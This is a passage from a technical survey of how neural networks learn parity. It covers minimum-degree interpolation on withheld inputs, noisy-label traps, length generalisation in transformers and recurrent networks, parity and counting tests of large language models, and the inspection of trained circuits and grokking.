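The withheld region can also be a single combination of bits. If the training set contains every case of two-bit parity except (−1, −1), the minimum-degree interpolator is x1 + x2 − 1. It gives −3 on the missing case, where the right answer is +1. If we keep only the sign of the output and translate back to zeros and ones, the network has learned OR instead of XOR.

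### Which networks learn it

The clearest proof concerns *random features models*, networks whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. Abbe and colleagues prove that such a network converges to the minimum-degree interpolator as the number of hidden units, and then the number of input bits, grows without limit. The result requires that the target depend on a fixed number of bits and that the hidden units respond to products of every relevant length.

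This happens because longer products need larger output weights. In a string of d bits, a random hidden unit contains any given product of k bits with a squared coefficient of order 1/d^k, so the squared output weights needed to build that product must add up to something of order d^k. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest output weights. With 15 bits and constants ignored, the squared weights add up to about 225 for x2x3 and 3,375 for x1x2x3. The fit with the smallest weights is therefore a mixture with about one part in 16 of the longer product, and that part shrinks as the strings get longer.

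The preference is weaker with ReLU units, which treat products of three and four bits about equally. Freezing one bit of a four-bit parity would then leave a random features model with no clear preference between the two products. Abbe and colleagues also prove results for two kinds of linear network, but linear networks can only add up single bits and cannot compute parity, so these results apply to parity only by analogy.

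Any mixture of the two rules in the example, (1 − α) × x2x3 + α × x1x2x3, fits the training rows. Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage. On the unseen rows the mixture outputs (1 − 2α) × x2x3, but the correct answer is −x2x3, so the sign is wrong until α passes one half. A network with a leakage of 0.4 has learned a good deal of the target but still gets the sign wrong on every unseen row, which is why Abbe and colleagues report coefficients.

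The main experiments used 15-bit inputs and trained on every row outside the withheld region, with ten repeats. A 12-layer transformer learned a function very close to the minimum-degree interpolator on all three targets, including two-bit parity with (−1, −1) missing. MLPs and very wide two-layer networks also tended towards the minimum-degree interpolator, but with more leakage. Raising the MLP's learning rate increased its leakage on two-bit parity, but the leakage never reached one half.

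In one exception to the preference for low degree, the transformer almost recovered the full product when its input had only the four bits of a four-bit parity, with one bit frozen. The preference returned once the researchers added a few irrelevant bits. The even-odd task has no irrelevant bits, so for small tables this exception could matter more than the general pattern.

Transformers in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions were another exception. Without explicit position information, their average leakage was 0.55 and 0.47 in two of eight arrangements of a two-bit parity within a 16-bit string, and at most 0.15 in the other six. Adding position information lowered the highest value to 0.17. The choice between the two rules can therefore depend on where the relevant bits are.

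### Training in order of degree

The preference for low degree can also be used. On strings with at most one −1, the parity of n bits equals the sum of the bits minus (n − 1), so a network can fit it without multiplying any bits together. If at most r bits are −1, products of up to r bits are enough to fit parity.

Abbe and colleagues turned this into a training schedule, the *degree curriculum*. The network first trains on strings with few −1s. Each time its loss falls below 0.001, the limit on −1s rises, until the network is training on the full set. They tried this with an MLP on full parity, raising the limit by four at a time for 16 bits and by one for 30 bits. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed. At 30 bits, the MLP learned parity with the curriculum but failed without it, even with 100,000 examples.

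Both schedules used the same random strings, so only the order differed. This makes the result a little surprising, because few random strings suit the early stages. Among 100,000 random 30-bit strings, about three have four or fewer −1s, and about 70 have six or fewer, so the first few stages must have been empty or nearly empty. Abbe and colleagues expect better results if strings can be requested as needed. The schedule also relies on the researcher knowing that multiplying by +1 leaves a product unchanged.

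### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that the pattern often breaks down when inputs take more than two values. In one experiment, each input was −1, 0 or 1, the target was x1x2, and every training example had x1 = 1 or x2 = 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is again x1 + x2 − 1. Their transformer instead settled close to

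½(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1x2 − x2² + x1²x2²),

which has degree 4. The unseen cases come out as follows:

| x1, x2 | Target | Minimum-degree interpolator | Transformer's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, 0 or 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The polynomial is a complicated way of writing the smaller of the two inputs. So the transformer did find an easy rule, though one of high degree, and the rule's outputs stay within the range seen in training. With two-valued inputs, the smaller input is OR again, so accuracy alone would not distinguish this rule from the minimum-degree interpolator.

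The comparison with the Boolean experiments is imperfect because Pushkin and colleagues trained for longer and used a learning rate of 10^−4. At 10^−5, the rate that had produced the minimum-degree interpolator on bits, the transformer's coefficients had not settled after six million steps.

Their proofs suggest that how inputs are encoded matters. Under the usual scaling, random features models can favour a higher degree than necessary when inputs are plain numbers. They favour the lowest degree again if each value is encoded as one of a set of points evenly spaced around the unit circle in the complex plane. The bits +1 and −1 are the two-point case of this encoding.

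### Changing the preference

A researcher who knows the structure of the target can build it into the network. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, did this with an attention mask, which controls how strongly each position reads the others. They designed a mask for each task and let training adjust it. Accuracy on the withheld region changed dramatically:

| Task | Standard transformer | With the mask |
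|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity | 0% | 100% |
| Cyclic products of three bits | 4% | 99% |
| Three-bit majority | 60% | 100% |

These are averages over five runs. On two-bit parity, both versions answered every seen row correctly. Putting the same pattern into the initial weights instead of a mask left two-bit parity at 0%. Ma and colleagues found that training tends to erase a pattern stored that way. On a fourth task, the mask cut the loss on unseen inputs from 15.0 to 5.4 but did not eliminate it.

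The mask supplies information that the training rows lack, so the transformer did not derive the missing answer from the data. But the experiment shows that a standard transformer scores zero because of the solutions it tends to learn, not because of a limit on what it can represent.

Abbe and colleagues gave a less specific hint. Their target was the sum of the 15 products of three neighbouring bits on a ring, and they left out of training every string whose first three bits were all −1. The transformer learned 14 of the products and replaced the remaining one with shorter terms. Its average squared error was 8.14, almost exactly the 8 that the minimum-degree interpolator would give. When they added a penalty for any change in the output after the bits were reordered, the error fell to 0.95. This hint was inexact, because only rotations and reflections of the ring leave the target unchanged,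 but it was enough to recover most of the missing product.

### Noisy inputs

Noise in the training strings can make a simpler rule the better predictor. Suppose the answer is the AND of three bits, but each bit then has a 25% chance of being flipped before the learner sees the string. When the learner sees 111, the probability that the original was 111 is only 0.75³, or 42%, so its best guess is 0 even for that string. Always answering 0 gets 87.5% of the noisy examples right, while AND gets 85.5%, even though AND is right on every clean string.

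Parity is a special case. The parity of a noisy string matches that of the original whenever an even number of the k relevant bits have flipped, which has probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)^k)/2

if each bit flips with probability p. This is above one half for any p below one half, so the best guess is always the parity of the string as it appears. For four bits and 10% noise, that guess is right 70% of the time. Majority over an odd number of bits has the same property.

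*Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers and LSTMs trained on noisy strings would learn the rule for clean ones, with 300 training runs for each network type and noise level. When the rule was the majority of three or five bits in strings of 20 to 50 bits, with 2,000 examples, the median transformer outperformed the best LSTM at modest noise levels. When the rule was the parity of four bits out of 20, with 5,000 examples, many runs of both network types failed, but transformers sometimes learned the parity from noisy strings, while LSTMs almost never did.

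These results give too favourable a picture of transformers, because on both tasks the true rule is also the best predictor for noisy data. Peters and colleagues then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to seven relevant bits within ten-bit strings, with up to 30% noise. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, with little overfitting. On clean strings, they usually did worse the more the best predictor for noisy data differed from the true function. That predictor was never more sensitive than the true function in the 3,200 cases. For random functions of many bits, the theory predicts that 20% noise lowers the predictor's sensitivity on average from about 0.5 to 0.34 per input bit.

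A low score in that experiment need not come from a preference for simplicity, since any learner that minimises its errors on noisy data would end up with the same predictor. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a target with a close rival. They chose one that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are ones, with 20% noise. Direct calculation shows that the best noisy predictor also outputs 1 when there are two ones:

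| Number of ones for which the rule outputs 1 | Accuracy on noisy strings | Accuracy on clean strings | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 (the target) | 62.0% | 100% | 3.5 |
| 2, 3 or 4 (the rival) | 62.4% | 89.1% | 2.6 |

The transformers moved towards the rival rule, while the LSTMs learned neither rule and largely memorised their training data. When the training objective also rewarded high sensitivity, transformers could learn the target rule, but only if the reward had about the right strength. Because the two rules differed so little in accuracy on the noisy data, this is reasonable evidence that the transformers moved towards the rival because of its low sensitivity. The reward did not help on a majority of four bits at 32% noise, where the rival fitted the noisy data much better.

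### One strong parity among weak ones

Paren planted easier rules in inputs made of several separate blocks of bits. In each block, the parity of half the bits matched the answer with a chosen frequency. In the tests with two blocks, one block held an eight-bit parity that matched the answer 85% of the time, and the other held a parity of varying length and reliability. Given at least 80,000 examples, both MLPs and transformers used the better of the two parities in every case.

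Next, Paren combined one parity that was always right with five weak ones that were each right 60% of the time. The weak blocks had two, four or six bits, and the strong block had between two and 14. A majority vote of the five weak rules would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples and 100,000 training steps, both kinds of network struggled to use the strong parity once its block reached ten bits. When the weak blocks had two bits, the networks failed only when the strong block had 14.

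The networks nevertheless reached about 99.9% accuracy, presumably on the training data. The weak rules cannot explain that figure, so the networks must have memorised many of the answers. On their own, both networks could learn a 16-bit parity block from the same number of examples.

The weak blocks may have done harm by adding varying bits that the network must learn to disregard, rather than by distracting it from the strong rule with easier ones. Longer weak blocks add more of these bits. Two-bit blocks contain the easiest rule, a single bit that matches the answer 60% of the time, so they should have done the most harm if easy rules were the main distraction, but they did the least. Replacing the weak blocks with random bits would help to separate these explanations.

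When Paren drew fresh examples at every step, the models could no longer memorise them. The MLP improved in every case, while the transformer often got worse and did not learn the longer strong parities.

In a final dataset, five parities of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 bits were right on 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of examples, respectively. Whenever one of them was wrong, all the less reliable ones were wrong too, so voting could not help. Trained on 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached about 78% accuracy on new strings, close to what the 8-bit parity alone would give. The MLPs mostly overfitted on that many examples but overtook the transformers when they had more data, though no network came close to 100%.

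### Whether the easier rule is a mistake

In the frozen-bit example, the training rows contain no information about what x1 does. A network that scores zero on x1x2x3 would have scored 100% if the researcher had chosen x2x3 as the target. Gaussian elimination could not distinguish the two targets from these rows either. Ignoring a bit that never changes is often sensible, and it shouldn't be called a failure of reasoning when the score depends on which target the researcher chose.

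Abbe and colleagues accept that "all bets are off" on unseen regions and present the test as a way to find out which solutions networks favour. It works well for that purpose, since a score of zero on parity suggests that the network learned the easier rule and a score of 100% means that it included the frozen bit in the product. But the test does not measure whether a network could learn x1x2x3 from adequate data. A single training row with x1 = −1 would contradict x2x3, and the number of such rows a network needs before it switches to x1x2x3 would be a useful measure of how strongly it prefers the easier rule.

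Whether the training rows determine the answer also depends on what the learner may assume. If it knows that only the number of −1s matters, as in the even-odd task, it can rule out x2x3. The training rows include strings with zero, one and two −1s, so the learner can work out three of the four unseen rows and has to guess only the string with three −1s.

The easier rule is harder to defend when the training rows contain indirect evidence against it. Abbe and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the first bit selects either the second and third bits or the third and fourth, and the answer is the parity of the selected pair. If the second bit never varies in training, the minimum-degree interpolator copies the third bit in one case and computes a parity in the other. Taking the parity of the selected pair in both cases fits just as well and is arguably the shorter description. Similarly,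 14 of the 15 products in the ring follow a pattern that the transformer did not extend to the last. Neither choice is strictly an error, because both rules fit the training data. But a network that misses a regularity visible elsewhere in its data has a weakness that the simpler x1x2x3 test cannot reveal.

In Paren's experiments with a fully reliable parity, the parity fitted every training row and none of the easier rules did. A network that ignored the parity had to memorise the rows that the easier rules got wrong. This was clearly a failure to learn, although in the hardest cases the cause may have been the difficulty of finding the parity rather than a preference for the easier rules.

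The trap set by Peters and colleagues is less clear-cut, because the simpler rule is the right choice for predicting further noisy strings. Yet the data contain enough information to identify the target. Among noisy strings with two ones in the relevant bits, 52% have the answer 1. If the simpler rule had generated the answers, the figure would be 82%. A training set of 10,000 examples contains roughly 1,100 such strings, so a learner that knew the relevant bits and the noise rate could easily tell the two rules apart. But ordinary training rewards only the best guess for each noisy string, and for these strings the best guess is 1 under either rule.

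## Inputs longer than those seen in training

Testing on longer strings is stricter than withholding rows from one truth table. The table for five-bit parity has no row for a six-bit string, so a learner that only stored answers has nothing to retrieve. A researcher can therefore show a learner all 62 strings of one to five bits and still test whether it found a rule.

### Updating one bit or counting all the ones

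The simplest rule that works at every length needs one bit of memory. The memory starts at 0, flips at every 1 in the string and stays the same at every 0. Its final value is the parity. On 1011 it goes as follows:

| Bit read | Memory before | Memory after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

A procedure that reads a string one bit at a time can compute parity with only two memory states, odd and even. Its full instructions are the four-entry table of an XOR gate. It uses the same table at every position, so it works on strings of any length. A chain of XOR gates does the same arithmetic, but each gate has its own table, and a chain built for five bits is one gate short for six. A short string can also cover the two-state procedure's whole table, since 0101 alone uses all four entries.

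A network could instead count all the ones at once. On 1011 it would add the four bits, get 3, and look up whether 3 is odd. For strings of up to 40 bits, this lookup table needs only 41 entries, while a truth table for 40-bit strings alone has about 1.1 trillion rows. But the lookup table has no entry for a string with 41 ones. Counting works at every length only if the network calculates whether the count is odd instead of looking it up.

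### Shallow solutions that are exact at one length

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied which kind of solution transformers learn. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads its input, and the two-state procedure is one of the smallest. A recurrent network can imitate an automaton one step at a time. A transformer has a fixed number of layers regardless of input length, so each layer has to do the work of many steps.

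They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. This definition concerns only depth, so a shortcut can be correct on every input of a given length, unlike the copy-the-last-bit rule.

Liu and colleagues proved that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The shortcut combines neighbouring steps in rounds. On 1011, the first round reduces 10 to a flip of the memory and 11 to no change, and the second round combines these into a single flip. A 100-bit string needs seven rounds. For parity, one transformer layer is enough. Its attention mechanism averages over all positions, which gives the number of ones, and its feedforward part converts that number into odd or even. The number of feedforward units has to grow with the input length unless the units are periodic, like a sine wave.

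The experiments used transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on random 100-step inputs for 19 automata. The transformers had to output the state after every step, which for parity means the parity of every prefix. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length, although training was unstable.

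In one test that kept the length the same but varied the share of ones, the transformers became less accurate as the share moved away from one half. A random 100-bit string has between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8% of the time, and only about 16 in a million have more than 70, so strings made mostly of ones have counts that hardly ever appeared in training. When Liu and colleagues sorted the results by the number of ones, they found the errors at these unfamiliar counts, as expected if the network counts the ones and then looks up the answer.

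The other test used strings longer than those in training. The transformer's accuracy dropped sharply on them, partly because it had not been trained on the later position numbers. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped, but did not make it accurate on longer strings. An LSTM was perfectly accurate on both tests.

These results are four years old, and later theory explains them more precisely. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealised eight-layer transformer can compute parity at every length. Attention counts the ones, and later layers calculate the remainder after division by two. This construction requires numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. The paper's results also imply that no ordinary transformer with fixed precision can compute parity at every length. Even where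 suitable weights exist, they are hard to find through training because parity is highly sensitive to changes in the input.

### What short strings leave undetermined

Suppose training contains every string of up to five bits. The parity of all the bits fits this data, and so does the parity of the first five bits. A rule that gives the parity for strings of up to five bits and 0 for all longer strings also fits. More data at the same lengths would not distinguish these rules.

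*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* turns this observation into a no-free-lunch theorem. If two rules agree on all the short inputs, they have the same error on the longer inputs when averaged over every target that fits the short ones, so any preference between the rules again has to come from the learner.

Testing on longer inputs resembles freezing one bit during training, because a five-bit string can be written as a six-bit string whose last bit is always 0. A learner that prefers the minimum-degree interpolator would therefore ignore the sixth bit and score 50% on the full set of six-bit strings.

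Parity requires a preference for treating every position in the same way. Recurrent networks have much of this preference built in, because they apply the same update to each bit. Part of their success on this task therefore comes from their design rather than the data.

A few longer training strings greatly change what a learner can infer about later positions. If it considers only parities, the label of the single string 000001 shows whether the sixth bit counts. In the same paper's addition example, a model trained only on three-digit numbers may ignore any further digits, but a few five-digit examples force it to use them. The paper also cites experiments in which a tiny share of long examples greatly improved results on long inputs. A claim about generalisation to new lengths therefore depends on the training data containing no long strings, which is easy to ensure in a small experiment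 but very hard for a language model trained on much of the internet.

### Recurrent networks at much greater lengths

A recurrent network can carry out the two-state procedure by storing a single number. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), the number starts at 1, and the network multiplies it by −1 for each 1 in the input. On 1011 it takes the values −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final −1 means that the number of 1s is odd.

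Several recent designs are linear recurrent networks, which multiply their state by a matrix that depends on the current input and then add new information. Computers can process the input positions in parallel, which speeds up training. Some versions restrict the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state in particular directions, to between 0 and 1, which excludes the −1 that parity uses. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains that extending the range down to −1 makes parity possible.

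*Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) restates a theorem by Grazzi and colleagues that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can compute parity at every length only if some eigenvalue is negative or not real. The proof uses strings made entirely of ones. Without such an eigenvalue, the state eventually settles at a fixed value, so the network cannot distinguish a long string of ones from the same string with an extra one.

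Rounding turns out to provide a way around the theorem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* gives an example in which each 1 applies this update to a pair of numbers:

new first number = 0.36 × first + 0.48 × second

new second number = 0.48 × first + 0.64 × second

The update matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 1. Starting from 0.12 and 0.15, exact arithmetic gives 0.1152 and 0.1536, and further updates change nothing. If the network rounds each product to two decimal places, it gets 0.11 and 0.16, and the next update returns it to 0.12 and 0.15. It keeps alternating between these two pairs for as long as the ones continue. The example shows that the theorem depends on exact multiplication, but not that trained networks use rounding in this way.

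The same paper introduces StateBench, a benchmark of long sequences of updates to a few variables. In one group of tasks, an update adds a number to a variable and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. Parity is the smallest case, with one variable, a divisor of two, and additions of 0 or 1. The researchers trained networks with 275 million weights on 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000:

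| Network | Adding with remainders | Swapping variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | accurate up to 64,000 updates | fails soon after 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | accurate up to 64,000 updates | accurate to about ten times the training length |
| Transformer | does not generalise reliably to longer sequences | does not fully learn even the trained lengths |

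Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, succeeded on remainders with non-negative eigenvalues. This surprised the researchers and led them to the rounding example. The task is slightly easier than its length suggests, because some updates overwrite a variable with a fixed value, which makes its earlier values irrelevant. But a sequence has at most 64 such updates, and the longest chains have about 21,000 dependent steps. A stored table could not produce these results.

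A network can have a large memory and still fail at new lengths. In *Continuous Memory Machines*, Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network with separate short-term and long-term stores and compared it with ten other designs and several modified versions. For parity, they trained networks of about 60,000 weights on strings of 1 to 40 bits. At 40 bits, every design did well except the ordinary transformer and the Recurrent Memory Transformer, which carries memory from one block of input to the next.

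The 40-bit result is good evidence of generalisation to new strings, because the training set of about 1.6 million examples covered at most one 40-bit string in 670,000. It doesn't test generalisation to new lengths, since 40 bits was within the training range. The test protocol extends to 1,000 bits, but the main comparison is at 40.

Regan and colleagues trained networks on lists of 4 to 16 items to output the four with the lowest priority values, in order, then tested them on lists of 50. The new design, the Continuous Memory Machine, got 72.1% of the output bits right, the Recurrent Memory Transformer 68.2%, and an older design with an external memory 55.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the new design was far from having a sorting procedure that works at any length.

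### Writing down the running parity

A transformer can gain a kind of recurrence by writing intermediate results and reading them back. For 1011 it would write the running parities 1, 1, 0 and 1, each the XOR of the previous written bit and the next input bit. Computing the parity of n bits directly requires a function of degree n, while each written step has degree 2 and uses only bits already in the text. The final answer is correct if every step is correct.

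Writing out the running parities also makes the search much smaller. For a 50-bit string, each step involves only two of at most 99 visible bits, so there are fewer than 5,000 pairs to consider, compared with about 10^15 subsets of the input. Each of the four possible combinations of two bits also appears often in training, so the learner does not need to see many whole strings twice.

In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write the intermediate parities one after another and gave them a bias towards nearby positions. These transformers remained perfectly accurate on longer strings and on strings with an unusual share of ones. The transformers that failed were also trained on every intermediate parity, but had to produce them all in a single pass. Reading back earlier answers therefore seems to matter more than having them as training targets, though the bias towards nearby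 positions may account for part of the gain.

As that bias suggests, the learner still has to find the right two bits at every step. It can do this on longer strings if it has learned to take the bit after the last one it used, rather than the bit in a fixed position such as 17. In a related argument, *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization* describes written reasoning as adding an intermediate value for each part of the input, which can make longer problems easier for some tasks. In the paper's simplified model of a transformer, labels for relative positions can help with new lengths in cases where labels for absolute positions do not.

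Written steps also have to be extremely reliable. One wrong flip reverses every later parity until another mistake reverses it back. If errors are independent, the final answer is right only when their number is even:

| Accuracy of each step | Final accuracy, 100 bits | Final accuracy, 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 57% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 57% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 91% |

A model that has learned the two-state procedure could still score near chance on a long string if it makes occasional mistakes. Researchers can distinguish it from a model that is guessing by checking whether each written step is correct given the previous one, which would be true 99% of the time rather than half the time.

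### Language models on parity and counting

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measured the *zero-error horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. This is the largest problem size for which a model, given a fixed prompt, solves every problem up to that size. For parity, the horizon was four bits. GPT-5.2 answered correctly for all 30 strings of up to four bits, but said that 11000 has an odd number of ones.

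The model had no tools in the January 2026 test. It apparently could not write out its reasoning either, since Sato tested the reasoning version separately. That version often failed to tell whether a short string of parentheses was balanced.

Guessing would get all 30 strings of up to four bits right about once in a billion attempts, so GPT-5.2 was not guessing, but 30 answers are few enough to memorise. Because a single mistake sets the horizon, a horizon of four is compatible with 31 correct answers out of 32 at five bits. The horizon can also change with the wording of the prompt. On multiplication, the horizon of one open model, Qwen2.5-14B, ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the same question.

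OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. Sato's parity result covers only GPT-5.2, so it should not be quoted as a limit of current models. More recent tests use related tasks:

| Task | Models | Written reasoning | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | apparently none | none | no errors up to 4 bits |
| Counting identical items, 2026 | 205 models | with and without | none | median limit of 50 items, highest 627 |
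| Adding with remainders, November 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | not specified | not specified | chance level by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The last row comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Each update takes between a few and a few dozen tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads, so the newer models evidently kept track over hundreds of updates on a task harder than parity. They would very probably avoid GPT-5.2's five-bit failure, though only a direct test could confirm this. They have not matched the small recurrent networks that the same researchers trained specifically for the task.

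In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave each model rows of identical items and found the longest row it could count exactly most of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317. The limits were abrupt and depended on the symbols used. One model could count 89 items separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs.

A model's counting limit is an imperfect guide to how it would do on parity, because a wrong count can still have the right parity. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave counts that were often exactly 100 too low, an error that does not change the parity. When Dai and Fan asked this model for only the last digit of the count, it was right throughout the tested range.

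Written reasoning had little effect on counting. In 77 models that could run with or without it, the median change in the limit was zero, even though reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. But on a task of tracking objects through a series of swaps, reasoning raised the limit in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6.

Dai and Fan suggest that notes help only when a model can match them to a place in the input. A note such as "after the swap of the cup and the ball" identifies a place, but a model can use "after the 73rd identical item" only if it can already count to 73. Ordinary parity strings fall between these two cases, and a string made entirely of ones has the same problem as the counting task. Copying each bit with a number beside it would mark its place, but both models that Dai and Fan tested began to make mistakes when copying a few hundred identical items.

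### When a model knows the rule but gives the wrong answer

A model that must answer immediately has to compute the answer in one pass through its layers. It can fail on a longer input because it has not learned the rule or because it cannot apply the rule enough times in one pass, and the final answer alone does not distinguish the two.

The object-tracking experiments distinguish, to some extent, between lacking the parts of a procedure and failing to carry the result from one step to the next. When the history became too long, models located the objects no better than chance. They could still report the last swap and use the correct state if the researchers supplied it, so they had the parts but failed to carry the result forward. In one open model, this failure began after only three swaps.

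The same check would be simple for parity. A researcher can first give a model the current parity and the next bit and ask for the new parity, which involves only four cases. The researcher can then ask for the running parities of a whole string, and finally for the answer alone. A model that passes the first two tests but fails the third has the rule and cannot apply it at that length without writing out the steps. If the model fails the second test, the first wrong line shows whether it misapplied XOR or misread a bit.

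Tool use needs a separate test, because a model that writes and runs a correct parity program shows that it can state the rule but leaves the program to track the parity. Sato adds that a model with access to a tool may not use it, because it may treat a short problem as easy enough to answer without one.

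## Inspecting the trained networks

Test scores cannot distinguish networks that reach the same answers in different ways, such as the single lookup node and the chain of XOR gates. A network that scores 50% may have learned nothing, or its weights may already be moving towards the rule. Researchers tell these cases apart by examining the weights and hidden units, or by changing them and seeing how the answers change.

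### Two networks with the same answers

Three-bit parity is small enough to work out by hand. Let c be the number of ones in the input, and let ReLU(z) be the larger of z and 0. A *counting network* needs three hidden units:

output = ReLU(c) − 2 × ReLU(c − 1) + 2 × ReLU(c − 2).

As c, the number of ones in the three-bit input, goes from 0 to 3, the output goes 0, 1, 0, 1. A *table network* has one unit for each of the four strings with an odd number of ones, and adds the units' outputs. The unit for 100 computes ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3), which is 1 on that string and 0 on the other seven. The unit for 111 computes ReLU(c − 2).

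Both networks get all eight rows right, but they break in different ways. Suppose a researcher removes one unit by fixing its value at 0, and reads any output above 0.5 as a 1:

| Unit removed | Wrong rows, counting network | Wrong rows, table network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | no such unit | 1 |

Removing any one unit from the table network makes its output wrong for one row, while most single-unit removals from the counting network affect several rows, because different strings share the same units. The exception is ReLU(c − 2), which appears in both networks and is active only on 111, so removing just one unit could make a counting network look like a table network.

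An *interchange intervention* tests a more specific hypothesis about how a network works by copying an internal value from one run into another. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network computes p = x1 XOR x2 and then p XOR x3. The researcher runs the network on 111 but replaces p with its value from a run on 100. Now p and x3 are both 1, so the network should output 0 if the hypothesis is right, even though the correct answer for both strings is 1.

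No set of units in the table network passes this test on every pair of strings. All four units are 0 for both 000 and 011, so copying from either string has the same effect, even though p differs. The counting network also fails, because its units have identical values for 001 and 010 while p differs. Failing the test therefore rules out the XOR chain but does not show that the network stores a table.

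### Fitting first and generalising later

In *grokking*, or delayed generalisation, a network fits its training data long before it generalises to held-out data. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) reports an example in networks trained to compute the parity of three bits out of 40. The networks had 1,000 hidden ReLUs and were trained with weight decay on 1,000 random strings. Training accuracy reached 100% early, while accuracy on held-out strings stayed near 50%, which is chance. Much later, held-out accuracy jumped to 100% without any new training data.

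The training set contained enough information to identify the rule from the start, since about 20 examples are usually enough for a sparse parity of this size. The flat part of the curve could hide a small early improvement, because the test set had only 100 strings, which gives a guessing network's accuracy a standard error of five percentage points.

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports the same delay under ordinary gradient descent for two relevant bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. It proposes a modified training method to shorten the delay.

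Whether grokking occurs depends on the amount of training data. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained the same network on samples of different sizes and saw grokking at intermediate sizes. With large samples there was almost no gap between training and test performance, and with very small ones the network never learned the rule. Stronger weight decay let the network generalise from fewer examples, but too much stopped it from learning at all.

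### Progress while the error stays flat

In their main experiments, Barak and colleagues drew fresh strings at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. The error still stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. This is a plateau rather than grokking, since training accuracy is also at chance, but it raises the same question of what changes before the error drops.

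The explanation starts with the first gradient. Suppose the bits are +1 or −1, so that the answer y is the product of the k relevant bits, and a ReLU unit has weights that are all +1. The gradient for weight i depends on the average of y × xi over the strings that activate the unit. This product contains k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because xi × xi = 1, and k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. The unit is active when at least half of the bits are +1, which correlates more strongly with shorter products.

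For 41 bits with four relevant, the average is about 0.0016 in size for a relevant bit and 0.00013 for an irrelevant one, a 12-fold difference. A batch of 32 strings estimates these averages with a typical error of 0.125, so a single step provides almost no information about which bits are relevant. But the signal has the same direction at every step, while the errors partly cancel. If the averages kept their initial values, the accumulated signal would match the typical accumulated error after about 6,000 steps and be twice as large after 24,000.

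Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure rose while the loss was on its plateau, and the rise was clearly distinguishable from the effect of random steps. Plots of individual weights showed the relevant ones separating from the rest. The loss improved visibly only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

A simplified network shows why the final drop is so sudden. It multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own group of bits with one relevant bit per group. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, so growth feeds on itself. With four groups of 100 bits and all weights starting at 1, their equations give:

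| Share of training time | Size of the relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 50.03% |
| 96% | 5 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 32 | 99.7% |

The relevant weights have doubled by the time three-quarters of the training is over, but accuracy has barely moved.

In ordinary experiments, training time grew roughly as n^(αk), where n is the length of the string, k is the number of relevant bits, and α is a small constant that depends on the network. If α were 1, doubling the length of the string would multiply the time by eight for three relevant bits and by 16 for four. The observed growth was close to the best that the statistical-query bounds allow, though the exponent grew on longer strings. For strings of up to 30 bits with up to four relevant bits, all 15 of the more robust network designs found the rule within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs at a suitable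 learning rate.

The timing is also evidence against training finding the right bits by luck. A random search is most likely to succeed at the beginning, but in a million runs Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start. How long a run took depended mainly on its initial weights, and much less on which strings were used for training. The plateau isn't inevitable, since wide networks whose units raised their weighted sum to the k-th power improved steadily from the beginning.

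### Dense and sparse subnetworks

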